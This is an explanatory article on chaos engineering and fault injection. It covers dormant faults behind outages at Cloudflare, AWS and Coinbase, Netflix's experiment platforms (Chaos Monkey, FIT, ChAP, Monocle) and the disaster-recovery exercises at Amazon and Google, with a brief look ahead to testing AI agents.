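# Chaos Engineering and Fault Injection: Finding Hidden Faults in Computing Systems and AI Agents

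## What is chaos engineering, and what is it meant to find?

Chaos engineering is the practice of deliberately introducing faults into a working computer system, under controlled conditions, to see whether the system keeps serving its users. Engineers use it mainly to find defects that have no effect in normal operation, such as a backup that does not work, before an accident exposes them.

*Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage* (Prince, 2023), written by Cloudflare's chief executive, describes a defect of this sort. Cloudflare carries and protects web traffic for other companies' sites. It ran its control plane, the website and programming interface through which customers change their settings, from three data centres around Hillsboro, Oregon. The data centres continuously copied data to one another, and were designed so that if any one went offline, the other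 two could carry on. On 2 November 2023 the largest lost power. Its batteries should have lasted about ten minutes but began to fail after four, well before anyone had restarted the generators. Most services carried on from the other two data centres as planned. But Kafka and ClickHouse, two programs that handled logs and analytics, ran only in the one without power, and some services that were meant to survive the loss of a data centre could not work without them. Customers had trouble changing their settings for about six hours, and the last services came back on 4 November.

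Cloudflare had tested this arrangement by taking each of the other two sites offline, then both together, and by switching off the part of the largest site that belonged to the protected group. It had never switched off the whole building, so Kafka and ClickHouse kept running through every test. Prince's list of remedies included "more rigorous chaos testing", including the complete removal of each core data centre.

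The usual definition of chaos engineering, from engineers at the video-streaming company Netflix, is experimenting on a distributed system to "build confidence in its capability to withstand turbulent conditions in production" (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017, *Chaos Engineering*). A distributed system is a set of programs that run on many machines and cooperate over a network, and production is the live system that real users depend on. The word "chaos" is a little misleading, since the method only works if the system's normal behavior is regular enough for engineers to predict it and notice a departure.

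### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three linked terms that describe more exactly what went wrong in Oregon. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, such as a wrong number in memory. A fault is the cause of an error. A fault is active when it is producing an error and dormant until then. A dormant fault becomes active under a particular input or condition, called the activation pattern.

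The chain can continue from one component to the next. A component fails when an error inside it spreads far enough to affect the service it provides to other components, and its failure is an external fault for those that depend on it. In the Cloudflare case, the data centre's loss of power was a failure of the building and an external fault for Cloudflare. It activated an internal fault, the dependence on programs that ran in only one place, which had stayed dormant while the building had electricity. Requests to Kafka and ClickHouse then went unanswered (the errors), and customers could not use the control plane (the failure).

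Many errors never cause a failure. A program may overwrite the wrong value before using it, or a spare component may take over. Masking these errors protects users, but Avižienis and colleagues warned that it can also conceal a gradual and "eventually fatal" loss of a system's spare capacity. For example, a service that keeps three copies of its data looks the same to users after two have gone bad. They also observed that most of the faults left in large, complex software after development are elusive, because activating one takes an intricate combination of internal state and outside requests that is rare and hard to reproduce. The psychologist James Reason, who studied industrial and transport accidents, used the related term "latent condition" for a weakness that designers or managers leave in an organisation and that does no harm until it combines with a local trigger.

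### Why ordinary testing misses dormant faults

Programmers mostly test the "happy path", a run in which the inputs are valid and every other program responds properly. *A Tool for Generating Exceptional Behavior Tests With Large Language Models* (Zhong, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) relies on earlier research for this claim and presents a tool to write the missing tests. Those tests cover exceptions, the signals that a program raises when something has gone wrong. *Exceptional Behaviors* (2026) reports that, of the methods (named pieces of code) that raised exceptions when the tests ran, half did so in at most 10% of their calls. This is at best weak evidence of a gap in testing, because one well-chosen call can be enough to test an exception. *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores* (2026) gives more direct evidence, from a search for behaviours of any kind that no test checked, in projects whose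 tests already ran most of the code. It estimates the gap at 17.5% and reports that exceptions were among the most common behaviours that developers had missed.

An older study, *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014), connects this neglect to serious outages. It examined 198 failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users. In 92% of those, the software correctly signalled a non-fatal error, but the code for handling it did the wrong thing. In about a third of the catastrophic cases, the handler was empty or only wrote a log entry, shut down the whole cluster of machines in response to too broad a range of errors, or still contained a programmer's "TODO" note. Netflix's engineers have quoted the 92% as if it held for catastrophic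 failures in general, but it rests on 48 cases, 21 of them from a single database, HBase.

The same study also contains an argument against breaking live systems. Simple tests of the error-handling code would have exposed the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures. Nearly all of the 198 failures could occur on three machines or fewer, and a unit test, which checks one small piece of code in isolation, could reproduce about three quarters of them. So a team that has never tested its error handlers can find many faults without experimenting on production systems. But reproducing a failure is much easier than anticipating it. Most of these failures required more than one event, and the order of events mattered in 88% of those cases.

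Some faults also don't belong to any single program. In *Chaos Engineering*, Basiri and colleagues described a service that returned a momentary error. A cache (a store of recent replies) saved the error and served it to everyone else who made the same request. They added that nobody could build a full copy of Netflix to test on. A unit test would not have found Cloudflare's fault either, because the problem was where the programs ran.

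### Protective parts, and the faults that collect in them

*A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues, 2017) describes Netflix as hundreds of small services that run on thousands of machines and call each other over the network, though viewers see only one service. When a viewer logs in, one of these services, called Gallery, chooses the rows of pictures on the home screen. The program that calls Gallery needs a way to cope if it doesn't get a good answer, and engineers have settled on a few standard methods over the years.

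The caller sets a timeout, which limits how long it waits for a reply. After a timeout or an error, it may retry by sending the request again. If that does not help, it uses a fallback, a substitute response, which in this example is an older set of rows from a local store or a set that is the same for everybody. A circuit breaker counts failed calls, and when there are too many, it stops sending requests for a while and goes straight to the fallback, which gives the struggling service time to recover. Redundancy supports all of these measures by keeping more than one copy of a machine, a program, a set of data or a whole site, so that another can take over.

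The code in these parts seldom runs in normal operation, or runs only in its easiest cases, so faults in it can stay dormant for years. When such a part does run, it can make matters worse. Basiri and colleagues gave an example in the platform paper. Service A normally calls service B, which calls service C. C becomes overloaded and returns errors. B's fallback is faulty, so B returns errors too, and A's fallback is to call C directly. C then gets more requests when it needed fewer, and the result is an outage.

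Something similar happened with timeouts and retries at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, in October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), a program that manages its physical servers had lost its registrations with many of them and had to renew them all at once. The renewals timed out before finishing, and each timeout queued another attempt. The program made no progress until engineers, who had no established procedure for this, limited the incoming work and restarted the machines it ran on.

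That outage began with a fault in the redundancy itself, a collision between copies of a program that could not have happened with only one copy. AWS runs three independent copies of the program, called the DNS Enactor, to keep the network addresses of its database service, DynamoDB, up to date even if one fails. One copy ran unusually slowly and kept retrying. It had checked at the start that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use, but that check was long out of date by the time the copy reached the main entry, and it replaced a newer list with an old one. A second copy, which had just finished applying the newest list, was deleting old lists and deleted the one now in use. This left DynamoDB's entry for the region empty, and none of the copies could repair it, so people had to repair it manually.

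According to AWS, the website where customers ask for support moved to another region during the outage, as designed. Engineers had built the website to bypass an account-data system only if that system returned an error. The system returned invalid data instead, so the bypass did not start and the website shut out legitimate customers.

An off switch can also contain a dormant fault. Cloudflare (2025) reported that on 5 December 2025 its engineers used a "killswitch", a mechanism for quickly disabling a traffic rule that is causing problems. They followed the standard procedure and had used the killswitch many times, but never on a rule that runs another set of rules. In that case, the code looked up a value that did not exist, a bug that had been there for many years. For around 25 minutes, the failure affected customers who account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

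An outage can expose known weaknesses as well as hidden faults. On 7 May 2026 the cooling failed in one AWS building, and trading on the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase stopped for about eight hours. Coinbase's *A postmortem of our May 7, 2026 outage* (2026) explains that the program which matches buyers with sellers ran as five copies, of which three had to be working. Coinbase had deliberately put all five in one place because distance would have slowed trading. Three went down, leaving too few to run. InfoQ's *Coinbase Postmortem Reveals How a Localized AWS Failure Triggered a Multi-Hour Trading* (2026) calls this a classic trade-off between speed and resilience, which seems fair. The outage also exposed dormant faults. The program could not start unless it could find all five copies, so engineers had to rewrite that part during the night. A defect in an AWS messaging service also prevented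 the service's surviving machines from taking over from the lost ones.

Cases like these show that protective parts can hold serious faults, but not how often they do, because companies publish long accounts of backups that failed and seldom write about backups that worked. One exception is Cloudflare's *Major data center power failure (again)* (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Hartman, 2024), which describes a test in February 2024 in which engineers deliberately cut off the same Oregon site. They found a flaw in the system that delivers logs to customers, but no customer noticed because a site in Amsterdam took over. On 26 March the building lost power again. The control plane was working normally seven minutes later without anyone's help, though analytics, which the company had not finished moving, stayed down until later that day. The company had also spent those months rebuilding its systems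 and adding machines, so the test can explain only part of this recovery.

### Fault injection, chaos experiments and game days

People use the terms "fault injection", "chaos experiment" and "game day" loosely, but they mean different things. Fault injection is the technique of deliberately introducing a fault, such as an error reply or a delay, and watching the response. It can take place in a laboratory, on a single chip or function. In a chaos experiment, engineers choose a measure of normal operation and state a hypothesis about it, then inject a fault for one group of users and compare them with a group they have left alone. They are ready to stop if the harm spreads. A game day is an exercise in which staff respond to a failure that their colleagues have caused or simulated. It tests people, instructions and access rights as well as software. Cloudflare (2026), for example, held a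 drill on 7 April 2026 with more than 200 team members, after building backup ways into its own tools for use when its network is down.

The technique is the oldest of the three. Engineers of fault-tolerant hardware were forcing wrong voltages onto chip pins and exposing circuits to radiation decades before the term "chaos engineering" existed. In the early 2000s, Jesse Robbins drew on firefighter training to start the GameDay exercises at Amazon, and Google has run a disaster-recovery testing programme since 2006. Around 2010, while moving to machines rented from Amazon, Netflix wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off random machines during working hours. The name and the written principles came later, and Basiri and colleagues acknowledged in *Chaos Engineering* that the concepts were "not fundamentally new".

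### Models, agents and tools

In all of these cases people had written the software line by line, and once they found the fault they could point to it. A trained model, by contrast, is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. A training process adjusts these numbers using examples, so nobody chooses them one by one. A language model is a trained model that produces text. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop in which it chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. Many of its actions are tool calls, which are requests to another program to do something such as search a database, run code or make a payment. In a multi-agent system, several agents work together and use one another's output.

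An agent's tool can time out or return an error, as Gallery can, or return a wrong answer that looks right. Engineers can put timeouts and retries around the tool, but what the agent does next depends largely on its training, and there may be no written fallback to inspect. Training can also leave a flaw in the model, an unwanted behaviour that only some inputs trigger, much as a dormant fault needs its activation pattern. The question is whether injecting faults on purpose can expose such weaknesses in models, agents and groups of agents before an accident does, and how much it shows when an experiment finds none.

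## How does a chaos experiment on a live system work?

Netflix developed much of the method on ordinary software during the 2010s. Its engineers first switched off machines at random. They later moved to controlled experiments, in which they introduce a fault for one group of viewers but not another and compare how many videos each group manages to start.

### Switching off servers, zones and regions

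Netflix (2011) explained the original idea with the example of a flat tyre. A driver with a spare in the boot may not know whether it has any air in it, or remember how to fit it. The driver could find out by puncturing a tyre in the driveway every Sunday afternoon and practising changing it. This would be expensive with a car but costs almost nothing with rented computers, because one program can switch off a machine and another can start a replacement.

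Ariel Tseitlin, then Netflix's director of cloud solutions, described in ACM Queue in 2013 how Chaos Monkey experiments on single servers. The program looks up all running services, and once an hour it picks servers at random and shuts them down. A team can change the odds for its own service or opt out. This tests only whether a service survives the loss of one of its own copies, and Netflix's engineers soon learned to design for that.

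Netflix's cloud databases got an unplanned test in September 2014, when Amazon had to reboot about 10% of its cloud servers to fix a security flaw. InfoQ (2014) quoted Christos Kalantzis, who managed the databases. He said he felt ill when he saw how many of his machines were on the reboot list, then remembered the Chaos Monkey exercises and thought, "Bring it on!" His account is better evidence of his confidence than of how well the databases handled the reboots.

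Amazon groups its data centres into regions, such as Oregon, and divides each region into availability zones that should not fail together. Chaos Gorilla disables a zone by either shutting down every machine there or leaving the machines running but able to communicate only with one another. In 2013 Netflix still ran Chaos Gorilla by hand, because it had not finished the system for rebalancing the load afterwards.

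Chaos Kong simulates the loss of an Amazon region. Netflix cannot switch a region off, so its engineers act as if it had failed and redirect its viewers to the other regions, as Basiri and colleagues explained in *Chaos Engineering*. The exercise shows whether the remaining regions can carry the load, but not how the machines in a failing region would behave as it failed.

Netflix was running Chaos Kong once a month when that paper appeared, and AWS's open-source blog later reported that Netflix had cut the exercise to under ten minutes. Haley Tucker, an engineer on Netflix's resilience team, said on *Break Things on Purpose*, a podcast from the chaos engineering vendor Gremlin, that the exercises by then took place every other week. The engineers alternated between moving traffic out and straight back, and leaving it in the other regions overnight. Service owners used to watch their dashboards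 anxiously throughout, but she said they had mostly stopped paying attention.

### Breaking one call between two services

A dead server is fairly easy to deal with, because the system can start another one. Tseitlin thought a server that still runs but replies slowly or sometimes returns errors was harder to deal with. Netflix's first tool for this was Latency Monkey, which delayed messages between services. With a long enough delay, it could also imitate a service that was down. Hochstein (2018), in *What I’ve learned doing chaos at Netflix*, recalled that only Chaos Monkey was in use when he arrived, and that Latency Monkey had been "too dangerous".

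Netflix then built FIT, short for Failure Injection Testing, which lets an engineer choose whose calls will fail. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes how it works. Netflix's services were mostly Java programs that used the same libraries to call one another, so the company could put the fault injection in those libraries. When a request arrives from a viewer's device, FIT can attach a label to it, such as "fail calls to the bookmarks service". The label travels with the request from service to service. When a program tries to make a call that matches the label, the library either returns an error instead or delays the call for a set time.

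FIT can inject only errors and delays, but many problems look like one or the other from the caller's side. A bad code release tends to produce errors, and a server short of memory or processing power tends to slow down.

An engineer can begin by attaching the label to a single account or to their own phone, as Tucker's team recommended for new services. This shows whether a fallback works at all. But some problems appear only when many calls fail at once, so FIT could also inject a fault into 10% of customer traffic, for example. Hochstein explained that engineers who inject too much hurt customers for no reason, but if they inject too little, they can't tell whether a dip in the graph is related to the fault.

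### The principles

*Chaos Engineering* sets out four principles: build a hypothesis around steady state, vary real-world events, run experiments in production, and automate them to run continuously.

Steady state is a measurable sign that the system is working normally for its users. Netflix mainly uses the number of videos that viewers start each second. This number rises and falls over the day in much the same way every week, so engineers plot last week's curve behind today's and look for a gap. They prefer video starts to internal measurements such as processor load because a processor can be very busy without any viewer noticing. The hypothesis is usually that the fault will not change the number of video starts.

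The "real-world events" can be anything that could plausibly disturb the steady state, such as a crashed server, a malformed reply or a sudden surge of requests. Past outages are an obvious source. In a 2017 book on the method, Basiri and colleagues added that engineers should inject only faults they expect the system to survive, a condition that people often overlook. If a team already knows that a fault will bring the service down, it should fix the problem before running the experiment.

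Experimenting in production is the most controversial of the four. Hochstein's slides open with a reviewer's comment on a workshop about chaos engineering that somebody had proposed for ICSE, a software engineering conference, in 2016. The reviewer wanted it rejected because accepting a workshop "pretty much endorses the topic". (ICSE published the Netflix team's own paper three years later.)

The book argues for experiments in production on the grounds of external validity, a social science term for whether a result holds outside the setting of the experiment. A test copy of Netflix would hold different data and receive different requests. Other companies' systems would behave differently towards it, and it would miss the changes that engineers make to the real system all day. A result from the copy may therefore not hold for the real system. This argument is convincing for a fault in the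 layout of the live system, like Cloudflare's, but much less so for an empty error handler, which a simple test can find. Basiri and colleagues recommended a dry run in a test environment first, and they accepted that some live systems are off limits, such as self-driving cars with passengers.

Chaos experiments are worth automating because their results go out of date. Netflix's engineers were changing the live system hundreds of times a day, and any of those changes could invalidate an earlier result.

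The book also has a fifth principle, minimising the blast radius, which appears in the March 2019 version of *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, the method's public manifesto. By these standards, Chaos Monkey does not run chaos experiments, because it injects faults without a comparison group.

### The bookmarks experiment

ChAP, the Chaos Automation Platform, adds the comparison group. Basiri and colleagues explained it in the 2019 paper using the example of the bookmarks service, which remembers where a viewer stopped watching. If bookmarks fails, viewers will lose their place, but the hypothesis is that they will still be able to stream video.

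In the example, a service called API runs on 180 servers and makes the calls to bookmarks. The engineer fills in a form with the fault to inject (failed calls to bookmarks), the service to observe (API) and the size of the experiment (1% of users). ChAP then creates two copies of the API cluster, each 1% of the original's size, which is 1.8 servers, rounded up to two. The copies receive no requests at first, because other services look up API by its name and the copies have different names.

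Every request from a viewer's device enters Netflix through a program called Zuul. Zuul randomly puts 1% of users in a control group and another 1% in a treatment group. It adds an instruction to each of these users' requests, which sends control requests to the first pair of new servers and treatment requests to the second. Treatment requests also carry the FIT label that makes calls to bookmarks fail. Zuul handles requests from the other 98% of users as usual.

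Each group gets its own new pair of servers, so the injected fault should be the only systematic difference between them. If the control group stayed on the original 180 servers, a difference between the groups might arise because only the other group was using a small, newly started cluster.

Hochstein called this arrangement "stickiness". Users stay in their group for the whole experiment, and each group stays on its own servers. If ChAP instead spread the same 1% of users over all 180 servers, about one bookmarks call in a hundred would fail on each server, too few to trip a circuit breaker. On the two treatment servers, every bookmarks call fails, as it would if bookmarks really went down. In their book, Basiri and colleagues recommended starting with the spread-out version, a low-risk way to check timeouts and fallbacks on single requests, and then running the concentrated one. Tucker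 noted from experience that some fallback is almost always in use somewhere at Netflix's size, but that a service returning only fallbacks can behave very differently.

A typical run takes about 30 minutes. Netflix's usual monitoring data lag by about five minutes, which is too slow if the experiment is hurting viewers, so ChAP also starts a separate job that counts successful and failed video starts in each group and reports them every second. After the run, a program called Kayenta compares the groups statistically. Netflix also uses Kayenta to compare new software releases with old ones. Its tests are non-parametric, meaning they do not assume the data follow a particular distribution such as the bell curve.

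Kayenta compares the two groups of users, mainly on video starts. It also compares the two pairs of servers on measures such as response time, errors and processor use. The server measurements can reveal problems that no viewer has noticed. For example, the treatment servers may have kept working but come close to their limit. Tucker's team passed findings like this on to the service's owners.

Equal numbers of video starts could also mean that the fault never took effect. To let engineers check, ChAP counts how often each protected call succeeds and how often its fallback succeeds or fails. If the fault took effect and the fallback worked, the control group has mostly successful calls and the treatment group has mostly successful fallbacks. The first ChAP paper, by Basiri and colleagues, illustrates this check with an example that used Gallery, the home-screen service, and sent 0.15% of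 requests to each group.

### Keeping the harm small

ChAP runs experiments only on weekdays between 9am and 5pm, when engineers are at work and can respond quickly. It stops an experiment automatically if viewers in the treatment group seem to be having too much trouble. Its test for this is cruder than Kayenta's, but quick. The automatic stop takes under five minutes, according to Hochstein's slides.

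Together, the experiments running at any moment can affect at most 5% of the traffic in any one of Netflix's three regions. If each experiment uses 1% of users, five can run at a time, or only two if the control groups also count. ChAP runs no experiments during a regional failover, when engineers are moving viewers out of a region that is in trouble, because the system is already under strain and the extra traffic would invalidate ChAP's assumptions about how many requests to expect. Tucker also described a "stop all" button that anyone in the company can press, so that nobody has to argue during an outage about whether an experiment caused it.

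The automatic stop was difficult to tune. Errors are rare, so a single faulty television that fails repeatedly can push up the error count for whichever group it is in. Netflix had to substantially raise the error threshold for stopping an experiment.

These limits have not always held. In their book, Basiri and colleagues admitted that some experiments meant for a small percentage of users had set off cascading failures and reached more people than planned, and that the team had to make an emergency stop. The code that decides whether to inject a fault can also fail. One of Hochstein's slides shows an error report from FIT, which had crashed while making that decision. FIT was part of a library that every application used, so a mistake in it could affect all of them. Hochstein advised having "damn good tests around your failure injection logic".

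### Monocle, and choosing experiments by formula

Netflix expected its teams to run their own experiments with ChAP, but only a few did so regularly. The resilience team then offered to work with other teams as consultants, but that did not lead to wide use either. Basiri and colleagues concluded that there is a limit to how simple an experiment on live traffic can be. An engineer has to know which other services their service calls, which of those calls can safely fail and how much delay to add, and then has to interpret the results. Tucker also cited a lack of time, since the same teams have new features to deliver.

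The resilience team built Monocle to design experiments automatically. It combines request traces, which show what a service actually calls, with monitoring data and the timeout and retry settings on running servers. Monocle handles two kinds of dependency, RPC clients and Hystrix commands. An RPC client is the code that sends a request to another service over the network. A Hystrix command is a wrapper, usually around an RPC client, that can supply a timeout, a circuit breaker and a fallback. For each dependency, Monocle can generate three experiments: an error, a delay that brings slow calls close to the timeout, and a delay that goes past it.

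This gives far more experiments than Netflix could run, so Monocle ranks them with two formulas. The first measures how critical a dependency is:

*criticality = type × traffic × (1 + number of retries) × number of linked parts*

The type value is 100 for a Hystrix command and 1 for an RPC client, because the team wanted to check the fallbacks first. The traffic value depends on the share of incoming requests that use the dependency. It is 0 below 0.1%, 10 below 1%, 100 below 10%, and 1,000 for anything higher. The linked parts of a Hystrix command are its associated RPC clients, and vice versa.

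The second formula ranks each experiment:

*priority = criticality × safety × experiment weight*

Safety is +1 if Monocle classifies the experiment as safe and −1 otherwise. The weight is 3 for an error, 2 for a delay near the timeout and 1 for a delay past it.

In an invented example, 40% of requests use a Hystrix command with one retry and one RPC client inside it. Its criticality is 100 × 1,000 × 2 × 1 = 200,000. If all three experiments are safe, their priorities are as follows.

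| Experiment | Calculation | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 200,000 × 1 × 3 | 600,000 |
| Delay near the timeout | 200,000 × 1 × 2 | 400,000 |
| Delay past the timeout | 200,000 × 1 × 1 | 200,000 |

With the same traffic and retries, the error experiment for the RPC client inside would score only 6,000. Monocle uses the scores only to rank the experiments. It then works down the list, skipping any that ran recently or that failed last time and still need review.

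Only experiments with a score above zero can run. If fewer than one request in a thousand uses a dependency, its traffic value is 0, which makes its total score 0, so Monocle never tests it. Tucker explained that the team was not interested in something that happens once a minute or once a week. That is a sensible way to use limited effort, but dormant faults tend to survive in rarely used code.

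An error experiment on a call with no fallback gets a safety value of −1, and Monocle does not run it either. If the fallback exists but has been failing, Monocle notifies the service's owners, who can fix it without an experiment. Automatic experiments therefore mostly test protections that already look sound. Monocle does not use lineage-driven fault injection, which works backwards from a successful result to find combinations of faults that might have prevented it.

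### The thread-pool fault

The 2019 paper describes one of Monocle's discoveries. A Hystrix command has a pool of threads, ten by default, and each call occupies one thread until it gets a reply or times out. In this experiment, ChAP added about 900 milliseconds of delay to one command, as if the service it calls were slow.

The delay left every thread in the pool waiting, so the command had to refuse new calls and return the fallback. After enough refusals, the circuit breaker opened, and for a while the command returned only the fallback. This happened because the timeout was too long for the size of the pool. It was far above the time that 99% of calls normally took, so the command kept waiting long after a reply would normally have arrived.

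Basiri and colleagues did not give the size of the pool in this case, but an example with the default of ten threads shows how a short delay can exhaust it. Suppose that 40 calls arrive every second and that each normally takes 0.05 seconds. They keep 40 × 0.05 = 2 threads busy. If the delay makes each call hold a thread for 0.9 seconds, they would need 40 × 0.9 = 36 threads. Ten threads can handle only 10 ÷ 0.9, or about 11 calls a second, so the command rejects the other 29.

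In this example, the experiment has to be concentrated to reveal the fault. If only 1% of the calls on a server were slow, they would keep fewer than three threads busy in total, and the fault would stay hidden. A test from an engineer's own phone would also miss it, because one slow call takes up one thread and leaves nine free.

The team solved this by shortening the timeout. With a limit of 0.2 seconds, the 40 calls in the example would need at most eight threads. Slow calls would still end in a fallback, but they would release their threads sooner, so when only some replies are slow, the other calls could still get through.

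### What the experiments found

Apart from this example, the published results contain very little detail. Basiri and colleagues wrote that Monocle had revealed "several cases" of badly set timeouts, and of fallbacks which showed that a service mattered more to the business than its owner had intended. Adrian Colyer, who summarised the paper on his blog, wanted more detail on how much the work had improved Netflix's resilience, but noted that the paper offered only that sentence. The paper does not report how many experiments ran, what share found a real fault or whether outages became rarer. Tucker said on the podcast that the team had "a lot of success with finding problems", but gave no numbers.

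Engineers could find some of the faults without an experiment. Monocle gathered settings that Netflix had kept in separate places onto one page, so engineers could spot mismatches by reading it. In one example from the paper, a Hystrix command timed out after 1,000 milliseconds, although the RPC client inside it could keep trying for up to 4,000. That may be acceptable for an unimportant call, but otherwise the later retries are useless because the command has already timed out.

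When an experiment raised an alarm, a member of the resilience team had to check the finding by hand before passing it on, because a false alarm would make the service owners lose trust in the team. Basiri and colleagues called this checking "time-consuming and tedious". According to Tucker, Netflix kept switching Monocle on and off, partly because it could find problems faster than people could analyse them.

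She explained that a fault and its effect can be several layers apart. In the case she described, a service deep in the system returns a faulty fallback. Every service above it handles the reply correctly and passes it on, until it reaches a television that cannot process it. The engineers see only an error on the television. Netflix runs on thousands of kinds of device, so tracing such an error to its source takes a while.

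Tucker said that Chaos Monkey still shut down machines every day but found few problems, and that the people who noticed it were mostly developers whose new clusters it had just shut down. Netflix kept it running to avoid losing the progress it had made. Tucker learned much more from adding a delay to a single dependency, because that might reveal a full thread pool or an open circuit breaker, and the owner would know what to change.

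### Tools in 2025 and 2026

FIT was built into Java libraries, a weakness that later tools try to avoid. A new version could take many months to reach every service, and Netflix's programmers were starting to use other languages, each of which would need its own copy. The 2019 paper mentioned Istio as an alternative. Istio is a layer of software that handles the network traffic between programs and can inject faults from outside them, whatever language they are written in.

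Companies starting now rarely need to build any of this themselves. Amazon offers AWS Fault Injection Service for its cloud, Microsoft offers Azure Chaos Studio for its cloud, and Gremlin sells its own platform. Chaos Mesh and LitmusChaos are free, open-source tools for programs that run on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing programs across many machines. These tools make it easy to inject faults, but a team still has to choose a good measure of steady state and interpret the results.

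Netflix has since used its platform to test other kinds of change. By 2022, AWS was advertising a Netflix talk on how chaos engineering had grown into "infrastructure experimentation". An unsigned wiki page, *Netflix ChAP (Chaos Automation Platform)*, describes a more recent use, in which Netflix tests new versions of its catalogue data on live traffic for ten minutes. The engineers had to adjust ChAP's usual thresholds because the test was so short.

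## What do game days and disaster-recovery exercises uncover?

A game day tests staff as well as systems. It checks whether people receive the alert, can log in, know where the instructions are and have permission to follow them. Netflix's experiments mostly leave staff out. The engineers who ran game days and similar exercises at Amazon and Google have openly described what went wrong.

### How an exercise runs

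Jesse Robbins's GameDay at Amazon began with briefings for the whole company. Staff learned the scale of the coming exercise, such as the loss of an entire data centre, but not which data centre or exactly when. They usually had a few months to prepare. Robbins expected them to spend that time removing all the single points of failure they could find, so the exercise could do some good before it began.

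Then Robbins's team cut the power to a real facility and let the systems fail. Staff received an alert in the usual way and followed their normal procedures. For one exercise, Robbins used his firefighter training to invent a fire. He wrote a minute-by-minute timetable for a full fire response, and the organisers phoned the operations staff with updates while posing as people who worked in the building. He wanted the exercise to be realistic enough to expose the special machines that some administrators quietly keep for emergencies.

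He recommended starting instead with small failures, announced in advance, and working up to whatever the organisation is most afraid to turn off, according to USENIX's *GameDay*, a summary of one of his talks.

Google's programme is called DiRT, for Disaster Recovery Testing. According to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*, it began with role-playing exercises. By the time Google published *Weathering the Unexpected*, an account of the programme, DiRT was taking down groups of machines and whole offices without notice. Both companies therefore caused real outages to simulate fictional disasters. DiRT stood out for running around the clock for 72 to 96 hours and for barring critical staff, experts and managers from taking part, to test whether anyone else could do their jobs. In one type of test, an entire team was out of contact for 72 hours and the others had to work around it.

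Kripa Krishnan, who ran DiRT, told staff three or four months ahead which week or month the exercise would take place, but not the exact time. Hundreds of engineers took part. Some responded to the failures while others, called proctors, followed the responders' conversations in chat channels. The big problems generally appeared in the first 24 hours. On the second day, teams in different places ran tests they had written for one another. By hour 72 people were exhausted, which Krishnan considered part of the test, because in a real emergency there may be nobody to take over at the end of a shift.

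Engineers from several departments had to review every test, and each test needed a plan to revert it. Staff in a command centre tracked all the tests in progress and stepped in to undo a test or repair the damage if something unexpected happened. A storyteller in the command centre made up the disaster. The organisers tried to label alerts as part of the exercise so that nobody would put them ahead of a real problem.

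Staff filed a bug report for everything they found broken, including procedures. Krishnan said that hundreds of services could generate a thousand issues. Sorting these into a list of repairs took a couple of weeks and was possibly the hardest part of the job, she said. Once the right people had the information, 80% to 85% of the issues needed little further effort from her team. The organisers later repeated the tests. In one exercise, Google retested some things that had caused serious failures two or three years earlier, and this time staff resolved them easily.

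### Dependencies that nobody had noticed

In DiRT's first major outage, Google took down the servers that manage its source code and found that several critical functions depended on them and had no second copy. For the next, larger disaster, it simulated an earthquake near its headquarters in Mountain View, California, by taking down a nearby data centre that housed internal systems.

Some teams tried to avoid the outage by moving their services from the data centre to their own workstations. Nobody could reach the workstations, because the organisers had also disconnected the Mountain View campus, on the grounds that an earthquake would also hit the offices. The dormant fault was a backup that depended on the same location as the original, much like Cloudflare's hidden dependency in Oregon.

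The outage also made the authentication systems, which check who is logging in, fail in ways few people had expected. This locked most teams out of their workstations. Unable to work, the engineers all went to dinner at the same time and overwhelmed the company's cafés.

In one exercise, offices elsewhere in the world were supposed to take over the on-call work, but sending them the alerts required changing a setting, which depended on a system the outage had disabled. In another, the organisers found that the paging system was in the building they had taken offline, so alerts piled up without reaching anyone. When the organisers undid the test, thousands of alerts arrived at once, and staff could not tell which were real.

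Bringing down a network in São Paulo once broke Google's links in Mexico through one such dependency, which Krishnan said the company would otherwise still not know about. Other dependencies matter only during recovery. After one test, many machines in a data centre would not come back online, and engineers took a full night and a day to work out that the site had run out of the temporary network addresses that machines request when they start. Robbins saw similar faults at companies he advised after leaving Amazon, such as installation software that could not cope with a thousand new machines. An experiment that redirects users for half an hour and then sends them back would probably miss faults like these, because nothing has to restart.

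### Missing authority and unread documents

Some of DiRT's cases revealed faults in the organisation rather than the software. An internal system for tracking approvals survived the simulated earthquake by moving to another site, as designed. It was useless there because everyone who could give the critical approvals, or appoint someone else to give them, was in Mountain View and out of contact. The dormant fault was that nobody elsewhere had this authority, which spare hardware would not have fixed.

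A simulated long power cut exposed a related problem. The data centre had to run on its generators, so its staff needed to buy a lot of diesel without approval from the usual people at headquarters. Google had a written procedure for emergency spending, but the staff didn't know where to find it. Instead, they found an employee who offered to put the whole six-digit bill on his own credit card.

The emergency communications plan had also gone unread. In the first exercise, exactly one person found it and joined the right conference call. In the next drill, more than 100 people found it, but the line could hold only 40. On another call, someone put the line on hold and everyone else had to listen to the hold music. The limit of 40 had probably always existed, but it had no effect until enough people had read the plan. This is a good reason to repeat an exercise after making repairs.

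### Failing in advance, and what exercises cost

If a service's owners already know that it will not survive a test, DiRT lets them "prefail" it. The service counts as having failed but keeps running, since an outage would teach nobody anything new. Engineers who say their service will fail usually know of a particular weakness. They cannot pass a service in advance, however, because the exercise is meant to check their belief that it will survive.

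A drawback of prefailing is that if a weak service stays up, the exercise also doesn't test how anything that depends on it would handle its loss. Kafka and ClickHouse stayed up in this way during Cloudflare's early tests.

*Weathering the Unexpected* reports that DiRT took hundreds of people away from other work for several days and caused accidental outages and, in some cases, a loss of revenue. It calls the value of finding failures early "inestimable" and gives no estimate of the benefit or the losses. The stories about diesel and hold music show that DiRT found real faults, but the organisers chose which stories to tell, and the stories don't show how many outages the programme prevented.

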